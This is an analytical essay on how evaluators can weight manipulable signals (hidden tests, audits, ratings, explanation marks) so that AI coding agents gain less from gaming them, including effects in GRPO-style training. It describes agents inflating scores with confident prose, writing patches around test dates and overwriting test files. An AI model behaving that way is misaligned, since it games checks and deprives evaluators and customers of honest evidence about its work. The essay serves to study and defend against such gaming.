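A signal's weight affects both how far the agent pushes the signal and how much each unit of that push adds to the total, so halving the weight quarters the signal's contribution to the inflation. The effort the agent wastes is half the inflation it gains. "The agent" can also be a developer or a training process.

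Suppose the weights have to add up to 1. Moving a tiny amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from signal $i$ to signal $j$ changes the total inflation by about $2\varepsilon(w_j\delta_j - w_i\delta_i)$. The evaluator can keep reducing the total this way until $w_j\delta_j$ is the same for every signal, which means that the weights are proportional to resistance:

$$w_j = \frac{1/\delta_j}{\sum_k 1/\delta_k} \qquad\text{with total inflation}\qquad \frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\delta_k}$$

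Much the same rule holds for financial benchmarks. *Optimal Benchmark Design* (2025) shows that when a benchmark is an average of prices, the best weight for each price is proportional to the marginal cost of manipulating it.

### The weights in the date example

The table below uses invented values of $\delta$ for the five signals. It compares equal weights with weights proportional to $1/\delta$.

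| Signal | δ | Equal weight | Signal inflated by | Adds to score | Weight by 1/δ | Signal inflated by | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.403 | 0.2 | 0.081 |
| Audit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.403 | 0.2 | 0.081 |
| Peer rating | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.101 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Requester's rating | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.2 | 0.014 |
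| Explanation | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.56 | 1 | | 0.20 |

Total inflation falls by almost two-thirds, from 0.56 to 0.20, mainly because the explanation now contributes almost nothing. But the model sets no upper limit on signals, and a signal that runs from 0 to 1 can't rise by 1.6. If every signal starts at 0.5 and is capped at 1, equal weights give inflation of 0.32 and the new weights still give 0.20, a reduction of a little over a third.

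The new weights also shift some of the gaming to the hidden tests and the audit. Inflation of each doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the effort spent gaming each quadruples. Together they now produce 81% of the total inflation, up from 7% under equal weights. An agent now gains most by guessing which dates the tests use instead of by polishing its prose.

This may be a bad trade for the billing company. Flattery and confident prose don't change the patch, but a patch written around the test dates is likely to be worse code. In the model, a point of inflation is equally harmful whatever its source. An evaluator who thinks gaming the tests does twice as much damage could double the tests' $\delta$ before calculating the weights.

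Mistakes about $\delta$ also matter most for the signals the evaluator trusts most. Suppose the tests are ten times as easy to inflate as the evaluator believed. With the weights in the table and the same starting point of 0.5, total inflation would be 0.32 instead of 0.20. The same mistake about the explanation would raise total inflation only to 0.21. The evaluator should therefore put most of its testing effort into the signals it plans to rely on most, even though they look the safest.

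### Steps that cost the same however far they go

Some manipulation doesn't get harder with each step. Once an agent has found a way to write to the test files, it can change all the results as easily as one. Suppose finding the way in takes effort equivalent to 0.15 points of the score and lets the agent raise the test signal by 0.5. This isn't worth the effort if the test signal has a weight of 0.2, because it adds 0.10 to the score, but it is at a weight of 0.403, where it adds about 0.20. Moving from equal weights to weights based on resistance would then give the agent a reason to attempt the attack that the evaluator thought unlikely.

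*Optimal Benchmark Design* also covers this kind of cost. When a fixed cost and a cost per step both matter, the best benchmark can be a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. The more the fixed cost matters, the more values the benchmark should discard. The unweighted median stays optimal even if some prices have higher fixed costs than others.

That advice suits a panel of peers, who all rate the same thing, but it suits the five signals less well because discarding the lowest value might discard the one audit that found the leap-year fault. For attacks that take a fixed amount of effort, preventing them (for example, by running the patch against a clean copy of the tests) is more useful than adjusting the weight.

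### Inflation that everybody shares

The rule above minimises average inflation, which may not be what makes a score inaccurate. If every agent gains exactly 0.56, the evaluator can subtract 0.56 from every score and recover the originals.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies how to weight several manipulable features of a person or firm so that the resulting score leads to accurate decisions. In the model, each feature is the sum of its natural level and the distortion that the person adds. People differ in both, and others see only the sum. Distortion has the same quadratic cost as above, so each person distorts feature $j$ by $w_j\delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ varies from person to person.

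If everybody has the same $\delta_j$, the reader of the features can predict the distortion and subtract it, so no information is lost. But if $\delta_j$ varies, a high value could come from good work and little gaming or from worse work and a lot of gaming, and the reader can't tell which.

Suppose agent A has the values of $\delta$ in the table and agent B has half of each. With equal weights, and ignoring the scale's upper limit, A gains 0.56 and B gains 0.28, which gives A a lead of 0.28 that has nothing to do with its patches. Weighting by resistance reduces this lead to 0.10. It improves accuracy here as well as reducing inflation because A gains twice as much as B on every signal. When agents' gains differ only by a constant factor, the weights that minimise average inflation also minimise the differences in inflation between agents.

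Agents may instead differ in their ability to manipulate just one signal. Perhaps all of them can polish an explanation equally well, with a $\delta$ of 8, but the $\delta$ for the requester's rating ranges from 1 to 5 because some developers choose which customers to ask. Under equal weights, the explanation adds 0.32 to everyone's score and doesn't change the ranking, while the requester's rating adds between 0.04 and 0.20. The $1/\delta$ rule would cut the explanation's weight most, even though only the requester's rating distorts the ranking.

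For accuracy, then, the evaluator should look at the spread of $\delta_j$ between agents. If gaming ability on one signal is unrelated to gaming ability on the others, the variance that gaming adds to the combined score is

$$\sum_j w_j^4\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_j)$$

Halving a signal's weight cuts its part of this variance to a sixteenth. Testing inflation on one agent can't measure the spread, so the evaluator has to test several agents from different developers.

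Shared inflation still wastes the agents' effort, and in Ball's model the amount wasted depends on the average $\delta$, not the spread. An evaluator who passes every patch above 0.7 also has to know how much inflation to subtract. And if every agent pushes its explanation's score to the top of the scale, subtraction can't recover the original differences between explanations.

Gaming could even improve the ranking if agents that are better at gaming also do better work. A more capable model, for example, might write both better patches and more persuasive explanations, so persuasiveness would be indirect evidence of a good patch. But a developer with a weak product may have the most reason to game. Ball assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality, which an evaluator could check by comparing inflation test and audit results for the same agents.

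### Sticking to the weights

Once the agents have responded to the weights, the evaluator will often be tempted to change them. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why it is better not to. They study one signal, and their main example gives natural levels and gaming abilities the same variance of 1. After the evaluator subtracts average inflation, the mean squared error from using weight $w$ is

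$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

The first term is the error from paying too little attention to the signal. The second is the error that gaming introduces.

An evaluator who ignores gaming would choose a weight of 1, because that was right in the old data. The error is then 1, the same as if the evaluator had ignored the signal. The evaluator might re-estimate the weight on new data, watch the agents respond, and repeat. The weight settles at about 0.68, where re-estimating no longer changes it, and the error is 0.32.

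The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. At 0.68, the evaluator is already making the best use of the data, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm to that use. Lowering it also reduces gaming, which improves the data, and this benefit outweighs the harm.

The lower weight of 0.59 works only if the agents believe that the evaluator will keep it. Once the agents have gamed less, the signal is more reliable, and a new estimate of the best weight would be about 0.74. If the agents expect the evaluator to adopt that new estimate, they will game more from the start, and the evaluator will end up back at 0.68.

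An evaluator with several signals may also need to stop the people who use its results from reweighting them. If it publishes all five signals for each coding agent, companies choosing an agent will combine them however seems best once they see them, and developers will respond to the companies' weights instead of the evaluator's. If it publishes only the combined score, the companies can't reweight the signals. Ball proves that such a score generally leads to more accurate decisions than showing every signal, even though it gives the companies less information. The combined score has no advantage when gaming reduces the value of every signal by the same proportion, or when there is only one signal.

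The published score still has to be right on average, or readers will correct it themselves. If the evaluator only lowered the weights on the easily gamed signals, the score would vary too little with quality, and a sensible reader would scale up the differences between scores. To prevent this, the evaluator has to raise the weights on other signals above what they would warrant on their own, which is why Ball's best score overweights some signals.

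One of his examples has two signals that are equally accurate before any gaming, with gaming ability twice as spread out on the second as on the first. Solving his equations for this case gives:

| What the evaluator does | Weight on signal 1 | Weight on signal 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores differences in gaming ability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Shows both signals to readers, who weight them | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
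| Shows only the combined score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3764 |
| Makes the decision itself, with weights fixed in advance | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

If nobody gamed either signal, the error would be 0.333. In the third row, a reader who could see both signals would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289, so the score overweights the first signal and underweights the second.

Almost all the improvement comes from simply taking gaming into account. Hiding the separate signals reduces the error by less than 0.2%, and fixing the decision rule in advance reduces it by about 0.6%. These gains would be larger if agents differed more in gaming ability, but in a case like this they don't justify much secrecy. Publishing the separate signals lets outsiders notice, for example, that an agent has excellent customer ratings but poor audits. An evaluator that makes its own decisions doesn't need to hide anything,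 since it only has to keep to the weights it announced.

### Resistant signals that carry little information

The $1/\delta$ rule depends only on how hard a signal is to inflate, so it can give a large weight to a useless signal. Suppose the evaluator adds a sixth signal based on the time of day the server received the patch. This is very hard to fake, so its $\delta$ is 0.1, and the rule gives it 67% of the weight. Inflation falls from 0.20 to 0.07, but the combined score now mostly measures the time of day.

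A useful rule must therefore include accuracy as well. In a simple version of Ball's model, each signal equals true quality plus an unrelated error. Let $n_j^2$ be the variance of that error and $g_j^2$ the variance of gaming ability on the signal. For an evaluator who makes the decision and fixes the weights in advance, the best weights satisfy

$$w_j = \frac{c}{n_j^2 + 2w_j^2g_j^2}$$

where $c$ is the same for every signal. If nobody differs in gaming ability, this becomes the usual statistical rule, with weights inversely proportional to the error variance. A very noisy signal gets a low weight however resistant it is. For a reader who reweights the signals afterwards, the same equation holds with 1 in place of the 2. The 2 appears because an evaluator who commits in advance also counts the gaming that each weight will cause.

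Hidden tests can resist manipulation and still be uninformative, for example when every candidate patch passes all of them. Adding tests with dates from 2028 would then help the evaluator more than giving the hidden tests more weight. Their resistance makes them valuable once they distinguish right patches from wrong ones.

The evaluator shouldn't aim for zero inflation. Under the formula, that would require giving no weight to any signal that agents can inflate, which would discard a lot of useful evidence. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) examines this problem for financial benchmarks, which are published prices or rates calculated from actual trades. Traders whose profits depend on a benchmark may trade just to move it.

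The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) is an earlier summary of their findings. A benchmark that removes every incentive to manipulate has to use the honest data inefficiently, so the most accurate benchmark leaves some chance of manipulation. The summary also recommends giving larger trades more weight, even when they are no more informative about the true price, and giving small trades almost none, because they are cheap to distort.

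An evaluator could similarly weight customer ratings by the price of the job. If every rating counted equally, a developer could set up a hundred one-dollar jobs and have a friend give each of them five stars. With weighting by price, those hundred ratings together count as much as one rating of a hundred-dollar job, so splitting a job into smaller ones gains the developer nothing. The developer and a friend could still fake a large job and return the payment afterwards, so the evaluator would have to check that payments are real. Weighting by price also gives small customers little influence, even though their ratings may be just as honest and careful.

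### When inflation is almost free

The basic result assumes that the effort required eventually stops the agent from manipulating the score further. This may be far from true for text written by a language model, because rewriting an explanation in a more confident style takes seconds. A $\delta$ of 8 for the explanation could therefore be much too low.

Suppose the judge model's mark for the explanation starts at 0.6, so it can rise by at most 0.4. The agent inflates the mark to its maximum whenever $w\delta$ is at least 0.4. If $\delta$ is 1,000, any weight above 0.0004 is enough, and the inflation adds $0.4w$ to the combined score. Halving the weight halves this addition, but the agent games the mark as much as before unless the new weight is below 0.0004.

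By then the signal has also stopped being useful, because either every explanation gets full marks or the differences in marks reflect which agents tried to exploit it. A weight below 0.0004 would avoid this but would be too small to affect any decision, so agents would fully exploit any weight large enough to be useful.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, too, the best weight on a signal falls to zero as the signal becomes arbitrarily easy to manipulate. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, prove a related result for rules that accept or reject people based on a weighted sum of features. Some of these features are manipulable, meaning people can change them without changing the outcome the rule is meant to predict. If the rule gives any manipulable feature a nonzero weight, almost everyone who responds to the rule will change that feature.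 They conclude that only a rule that uses no manipulable features prevents manipulation entirely.

The evaluator can still use some signals that an agent can change. Chen and colleagues point out that such signals may still be good predictors, and changing them can take enough effort that they keep most of their value. A free-form explanation, though, should probably get zero weight in any score that developers care about, which is another reason to give credit only for claims that the log confirms.

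### One act that moves several signals

The derivation also assumed that inflating each signal takes the agent separate effort. But a single explanation can raise four of the five signals, so the evaluator has to add up the explanation's effects on all four.

Let the loading $\ell_j$ be the rise in signal $j$ when the agent improves its presentation by one unit. In the example, the invented loadings are 1 for the explanation mark, 0.6 for the requester's rating, 0.4 for the peer rating and 0.1 for the audit. Presentation doesn't affect the hidden tests. With weights by resistance, the influence of presentation on the combined score is

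$$\sum_j w_j\ell_j = 0.025 + 0.040 + 0.040 + 0.040 = 0.146$$

after rounding. The explanation's own weight is 2.5%, but presentation keeps about 15% influence, almost six times as much. The audit contributes more to this than the explanation does. Its loading is only 0.1, but its weight is 16 times as large.

The squared term makes the difference even larger. If the agent makes a single effort to improve presentation, also with a $\delta$ of 8, the inflation is $0.146^2 \times 8$, or 0.17, compared with 0.005 for the explanation in the earlier table. Some of the 0.17 overlaps with the inflation the table already counts for the requester, peer and auditor, so the evaluator shouldn't add the two figures. But anyone who looked only at the explanation's row would underestimate the reward for good prose by a factor of more than 30.

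Changing the weights again doesn't help much here, and controlling who reads the explanation is more effective. If the evaluator drops the explanation mark and spreads its weight across the other signals, presentation still has 12% influence. If the evaluator keeps the mark but hides the explanation from the requester until she has given her rating, that influence falls to 10.6%. Hiding the explanation from the peer as well reduces it to 6.6%.

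Inflating one signal can also make another easier to inflate. For example, an agent that has worked out the auditor's checklist can use it to impress the peer. Chen and colleagues prove that, however hard the signals are to inflate, some interaction of this kind would make gaming easier for everyone who responds to the rule. An evaluator who tests each signal separately will miss such interactions.

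*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a platform that combines opinions from several channels. For example, a council might read comments from a website, a public meeting and a mailing list. People can exaggerate their views by a different amount on each channel, with a penalty that depends on the channel. Each person wants the final result to be closer to their own opinion, whereas coding agents all want a higher score.

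Here too, a person's power to change the result depends on the square of their influence on each channel, divided by the effort it takes to exaggerate there. Spreading attention over more channels therefore weakens manipulation. In the paper's main case, where the same people are influential on every channel, giving any new channel a small weight reduces any existing distortion. For coding agents, this would mean that adding any signal with a low enough weight reduces inflation. But the model assumes that exaggerating on each channel takes separate effort, which isn't true when a single explanation sways four readers.

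Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also work out the best weights. They measure a channel's vulnerability by how strongly ease of exaggeration on it is associated with opinions on one side of the average, counting influential people more. If exaggerating is easier for one side on some channels and for the other side on others, the platform can choose weights that make the distortions cancel out. If it is easier for the same side on every channel, each channel's best weight is roughly inversely proportional to its vulnerability, with a correction for the total manipulation it allows.

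In the paper's example with six people and two channels, the vulnerabilities are 0.225 and 0.748. Simple inverse weighting gives the second channel 23.2% of the attention, and the exact formula corrects this slightly, to 22.0%. The distortion is 0.143 at the best weights, compared with 0.174 if the platform uses only the first channel and 0.441 if it uses only the second. The paper's explanation of the correction is slightly misleading. It says that channels with more total manipulation get extra weight, but here the second channel has more total manipulation and the correction lowers its weight, because total manipulation matters in the formula only relative to vulnerability.

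The result supports the general idea of giving less weight to vulnerable inputs, but it is mathematical and uses invented numbers. Ball's warning also holds in this different setting. Easy exaggeration does no harm by itself if the people who can exaggerate hold typical opinions, because their efforts cancel out.

One remedy in the paper is to link people's identities so that they have to say the same thing in every channel. This reduces each person's power to manipulate, or at worst leaves it unchanged, because they can no longer exaggerate only where it is easiest. An evaluator could similarly require the agent to give all readers the same explanation, so that it can't promise the requester one thing and tell the auditor another. But if writing an explanation that persuades all readers takes the agent no more effort than writing for one, this rule doesn't reduce the influence of presentation.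 Linking also doesn't always reduce the overall distortion. In the six-person example, the distortion with linking is 0.148, slightly worse than with the best weights without it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports the best direct test of weighting by resistance. The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned to change their behaviour to get larger loans. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid cash rewards instead.

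They first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In some weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. Each extra cent of reward raised the number of texts by about 24.5, weekend calls to people outside the user's contacts by 1.2, and the number of people called during working hours by 0.5. People could change outgoing calls and texts more easily than incoming ones, and simple measures such as average call length more easily than complicated ones such as how much call length varied.

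They then built two kinds of scoring rule to guess things like a person's income. The standard rule used the behaviours that had predicted income before anyone had a reason to game the rule. The robust rule also accounted for how people would respond, and gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much people knew about the rule.

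The robust rules were more accurate overall. Explaining the rule to participants, who could earn money by gaming it, made the standard rules perform 23% worse on average, but the robust rules only about 8% worse. So weighting by resistance to manipulation removed roughly two-thirds of the loss from explaining the rule.

People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile could game the rules 2.5 times as easily as someone at the 10th. Ball, like Frankel and Kartik, attributes the damage from gaming to this variation, because subtracting an average can't remove it.

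However, a robust rule can only protect the information already in its inputs, and here the inputs contained little information about income or intelligence. Before any gaming, a regression on twelve phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores. The simpler three-behaviour rules that participants faced explained 1.8% for income and 0.4% for intelligence. Overall phone activity was much easier to predict.

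The experiment also provides little evidence about acts that move several signals. Paying people for missed outgoing calls seemed to increase the number of texts they sent by about 4 for each cent, though this could be chance. (The paper's text attributes this effect to missed incoming calls, but its results table shows no such effect for them.) These cross-effect estimates were so noisy that Björkegren and colleagues set them all to zero in the final rules. An evaluator with a few dozen inflation tests would have the same difficulty, and might do better to trace who reads what than to estimate every cross-effect from data.

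A computer simulation in the same paper shows how the rule behaves when gaming is severe. One behaviour predicts the outcome very well but is the easiest to change, and two others predict it weakly but are harder to change. The simulation is deliberately extreme, to show how standard methods can fail:

| Rule | Weights on the three behaviours | Error if nobody games | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
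| Ordinary regression | 3.04, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Regression after two updates | 0.17, 0.44, 0.14 | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Regression after 1,000 updates | 0.49, 0.58, −0.12 | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Robust rule, correct costs | 0.50, 0.54, −0.10 | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Robust rule, wrong costs | 0.66, 0.72, −0.35 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The robust rule does much worse than ordinary regression if nobody games it, so an evaluator who overestimates gaming loses accuracy unnecessarily. Once people respond to the weights, the robust rule has much lower error. In the last row, the rule is set as if every behaviour were twice as hard to change as it is, and it ignores all cross-effects. Its error is over five times that of the correct robust rule, but still far below that of ordinary regression. Updating the weights after each round of gaming eventually gets close to the robust rule, but the error is still 626 after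 the first update, and matching the robust rule takes more than a thousand rounds.

This suggests that rough estimates of resistance are worth using in the billing example. An evaluator who knows only that explanations are much easier to inflate than audits can avoid the worst weights. But the 8% figure may not hold for AI agents, because the Kenyan participants had to send real texts and make real calls, while a coding agent can rewrite its explanation any number of times.

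## Training on the weighted score

Weighting by resistance assumes that an agent gains $w_j$ points for every point it adds to signal $j$. This is true of a published score, but when a developer trains an agent on the score, the training method usually rescales it first. The agent's incentive to raise signal $j$ can then be very different from the weight the evaluator chose.

### Only differences between attempts count

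Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same job. The model makes several attempts, say eight, and attempt $i$ gets a combined score $S_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{s}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average of the eight scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Anything that adds the same amount to all eight scores cancels out, so a signal teaches the model only through differences between attempts.

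Suppose the evaluator gives the hidden tests a weight of 0.9 and the judge model's mark for the explanation a weight of 0.1. An attempt scores 1 on the tests if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The judge marks out of 10, and the evaluator forgets to rescale the marks, which have a standard deviation of 2 points. Seven of the eight attempts pass.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) gives the variance of a pass/fail signal with pass rate $p$ as $p(1-p)$. Here the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7/8 \times 1/8}$, or 0.33. The tests therefore contribute a spread of 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.30, and the explanation contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. The tests have only one and a half times the influence of the explanation, even though their weight is nine times as large.

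If all eight attempts pass, the tests contribute nothing. With $x_i$ as the explanation mark and $s_x$ as the standard deviation of the marks, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{0.1(x_i - \bar{x})}{0.1\,s_x} = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{s_x}$$

The weight has cancelled out. A weight of 0.001 would give practically the same advantages, and the explanation supplies all the pressure.

Putting the marks on a scale from 0 to 1 corrects the first problem but not the second. The table shows how much advantage an attempt gains from an explanation one standard deviation better, assuming that explanation marks are unrelated to test results:

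| Scale of the marks | Spread from explanation | Gain when seven pass | Gain when all eight pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1 |

With the marks correctly scaled, the reward for better prose rises about fifteenfold once the last failing attempt disappears.

The same happens when every attempt fails. *RLVP* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a bug fix that all fail the hidden test, so the model learns nothing from the test result. It adds a bonus for running tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or for editing test files. *TRCA* (2026) similarly relies mainly on a signal about individual steps when all attempts succeed or all fail.

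A second signal is useful in such groups because the model would otherwise learn nothing from them. But that signal alone then determines what the model learns from them, so it should be hard to inflate. A bonus for a test run that the system's log confirms is a much better choice than a mark for the explanation.

### Incomplete tests run out early

If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, all eight pass with probability $p^8$. That is 6% of groups at a pass rate of 70%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. So as the model improves, the tests stop providing a training signal on more and more jobs.

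Incomplete tests cause this before the work is good. Suppose 95% of attempts at the billing bug give the right date in ordinary years, but only 40% also handle leap years. The hidden tests use only 2025 and 2026, so all eight attempts pass in 66% of groups. The attempts in those groups still differ in quality, but training rewards only the explanation. If the tests included a leap year, all eight would pass in less than 0.1% of groups.

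When every attempt in a group passes the tests, lowering the explanation's weight has no effect. Adding harder tests helps because the scores then reflect differences in the code again. The evaluator should therefore record how often every attempt in a group passes and, if that rate rises, look for missing tests before treating the rise as an improvement.

Another option is to leave such jobs out of training. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* makes a few trial attempts at each job and continues only with jobs whose pass rate falls in a chosen range. This filter is meant to save computation. It would also remove many groups in which only the explanation counts, but it would not teach the model about leap years.

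### Normalising each signal separately

GRPO also loses information when it adds signals before rescaling them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two attempts and two pass/fail rewards. If the first attempt earns neither reward and the second earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second earns both.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each signal within the group before adding:

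$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

It then normalises the sums again across all the jobs in the batch. In the example, the second attempt's advantage before this last step is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

For the coding agent, GDPO restores the intended nine-to-one ratio whenever the tests separate the attempts. It also helps when all eight attempts pass, because its final rescaling uses other jobs too. In an all-pass group, an explanation one standard deviation above average gains about 0.16 if the tests still separate attempts on half the jobs in the batch, compared with 1 under GRPO. It gains 0.33 if they do so on only a tenth of the jobs, and 1 again if they do so on none. GDPO therefore delays the point at which the explanation dominates training, but cannot prevent it if the tests stop separating attempts on every job.

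Separate normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. If seven explanations get 7.0 and one gets 7.1, GDPO treats the last one as if it had got 10.

Liu and colleagues found that GDPO usually did better than GRPO at tool use, mathematics and coding. But under both methods, when they rewarded a model for correct and short answers, it maximised the easier length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to hard competition problems exceeded the length limit, while cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

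### Correlated and saturated signals

Later methods address other ways a reward's influence on training can differ from its assigned weight. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes the number GRPO divides by. In the paper's example with three rewards, one reward varies on a much larger scale and accounts for 91% of the variance that determines this number. The method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so each reward that varies counts equally there.

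The method leaves the weighted differences unchanged, so the ratio of 0.30 to 0.20 in the coding example would remain. But in a group where every attempt passes, the new denominator is 1, and a rescaled explanation mark one standard deviation above average gains only 0.02. The small weight therefore still limits the mark's effect, even though nothing else separates the attempts. On a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model passed all the tests 24.1% of the time after this training and 15.8% after GRPO. However, fewer of its programs ran without errors after this training (80.7%) than after GRPO (85.5%).

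Signals that rise and fall together cause a different distortion. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that, after separate normalisation, the covariance between signal $k$ and the total is

$$w_k + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\rho_{jk}$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between two signals. If the judge's mark, the requester's rating and the peer rating each have a weight of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other, each one moves with the total as if it had a weight of 0.26. That is likely when all three readers rely on the same explanation.

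Their remedy, whitening, transforms the signals so that they are uncorrelated before adding them. This can backfire badly. With two signals weighted $a > b$, whitening gives the lighter one a negative weight when

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

If the test score has a weight of 0.9 and the explanation score 0.1, whitening would make training favour worse explanations among patches with the same test result once the correlation between the scores exceeds only 0.22. In a mathematics experiment where the two rewards were almost identical, the reward with the smaller weight, which was for correct formatting, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In a tool-use task with three or four rewards, whitening gave a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

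*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of any signal close to its maximum. It multiplies the signal's weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is how far up its scale the signal's average is, from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The paper mostly applies this to correctness and response length. Length was the easier goal, so the method moved effort towards correctness, and accuracy was higher than with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. Each of those configurations had only one training run.

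The same rule could do harm if applied to the billing program. Suppose the average test score is 0.98, the average explanation mark is 0.6, and $\gamma$ is 1. The weight of the tests falls from 0.9 to 0.018 and the weight of the explanation falls from 0.1 to 0.04, so the explanation now counts more than twice as much as the tests. The rule reduces the weight of the tests as if the model had learned the task, but the tests don't cover leap years. Wang and colleagues warn that a score's distance from the top of the scale may not match how much it can actually improve.

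None of these methods can distinguish inflation from quality on its own, because each uses only the scores. If an explanation mark rises by 0.3, the calculation is the same whether the agent tested more dates or wrote more confidently. In *Two is better than one*, for example, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without correct answers, using agreement between attempts and the model's own confidence as rewards. When they combined the rewards before normalising, confidence dominated the updates by about a factor of ten. Normalising the rewards separately reduced that imbalance, but the model still degenerated around step 240 unless they added another safeguard.

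### Rare, very large errors

An attempt's combined score is its real quality plus the errors in the signals. Selecting only the highest scores therefore favours both excellent work and work whose score is greatly inflated by a signal's error. Which is more common among the selected attempts depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rarer slowly, so very large errors still occur occasionally.

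As an illustration, suppose real quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One signal has an error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. A weight of 0.1 makes every error ten times smaller, but the chance of a large one still falls slowly:

| Points above average | Quality alone adds this much | Error adds this much, weight 0.1 | Error adds this much, weight 0.05 |
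|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 10,000 |

Large errors are about as common as good work at 3 points, but over a thousand times as common at 5 points. Halving the weight makes large errors a quarter as common, but they still outnumber good work at slightly higher scores.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result for cases where quality and error are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of attempts scoring above a cutoff falls back to the average for all attempts as the cutoff rises, so extreme selection does not improve average quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently light and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps finding better work.

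*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selecting for high scores can also be harmful. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term weak Goodhart for cases where selection is useless and strong Goodhart for cases where it is harmful.

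These are mathematical results about simple models that assume error is independent of quality, which is rarely true in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and shows that both the error's tail and its link to quality matter. In one of its examples, large errors go with low quality, and quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail doesn't guarantee safety.

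Developers often penalize a model for moving far from its starting version, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't solve the problem for heavy-tailed rewards. A model can change its behaviour in very few cases and still raise its average score a lot. For example, if one attempt in 100,000 scores a million, the average rises by 10.

They also examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about similar reward models, but both are small and old. Signals such as a program's speed-up or a count of resolved complaints may not have light tails.

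Bounding a signal prevents one extreme value from outweighing everything else in the score. For example, an explanation mark between 0 and 1 with a weight of 0.1 can add at most 0.1 to the score. Bad work can still get too high a mark, and selection will still favor that work.

GRPO also limits the effect of a single attempt, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65. But an extreme score makes the other attempts hard to tell apart. If one explanation gets a raw mark of 1,000, the difference in advantage between passing and failing the tests falls from about 2.5 to about 0.03 for the other seven attempts. The evaluator should limit the signal before it reaches GRPO.

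### Caps, gates and minimum rules

Besides lowering a weight, the evaluator can cap a signal, count it only after the work passes a required check, or use the lowest signal as the score.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Some of the gain from each point of inflation | The signal's honest information counts for less |
| Cap | Any gain above the limit | Differences between good and excellent work above the limit |
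| Gate | Making up for a failed condition with other signals | One wrong failure removes the whole score; too few passes leave little to learn from |
| Minimum | Making up for the lowest signal with any other | The noisiest or most easily gamed signal may decide the score |

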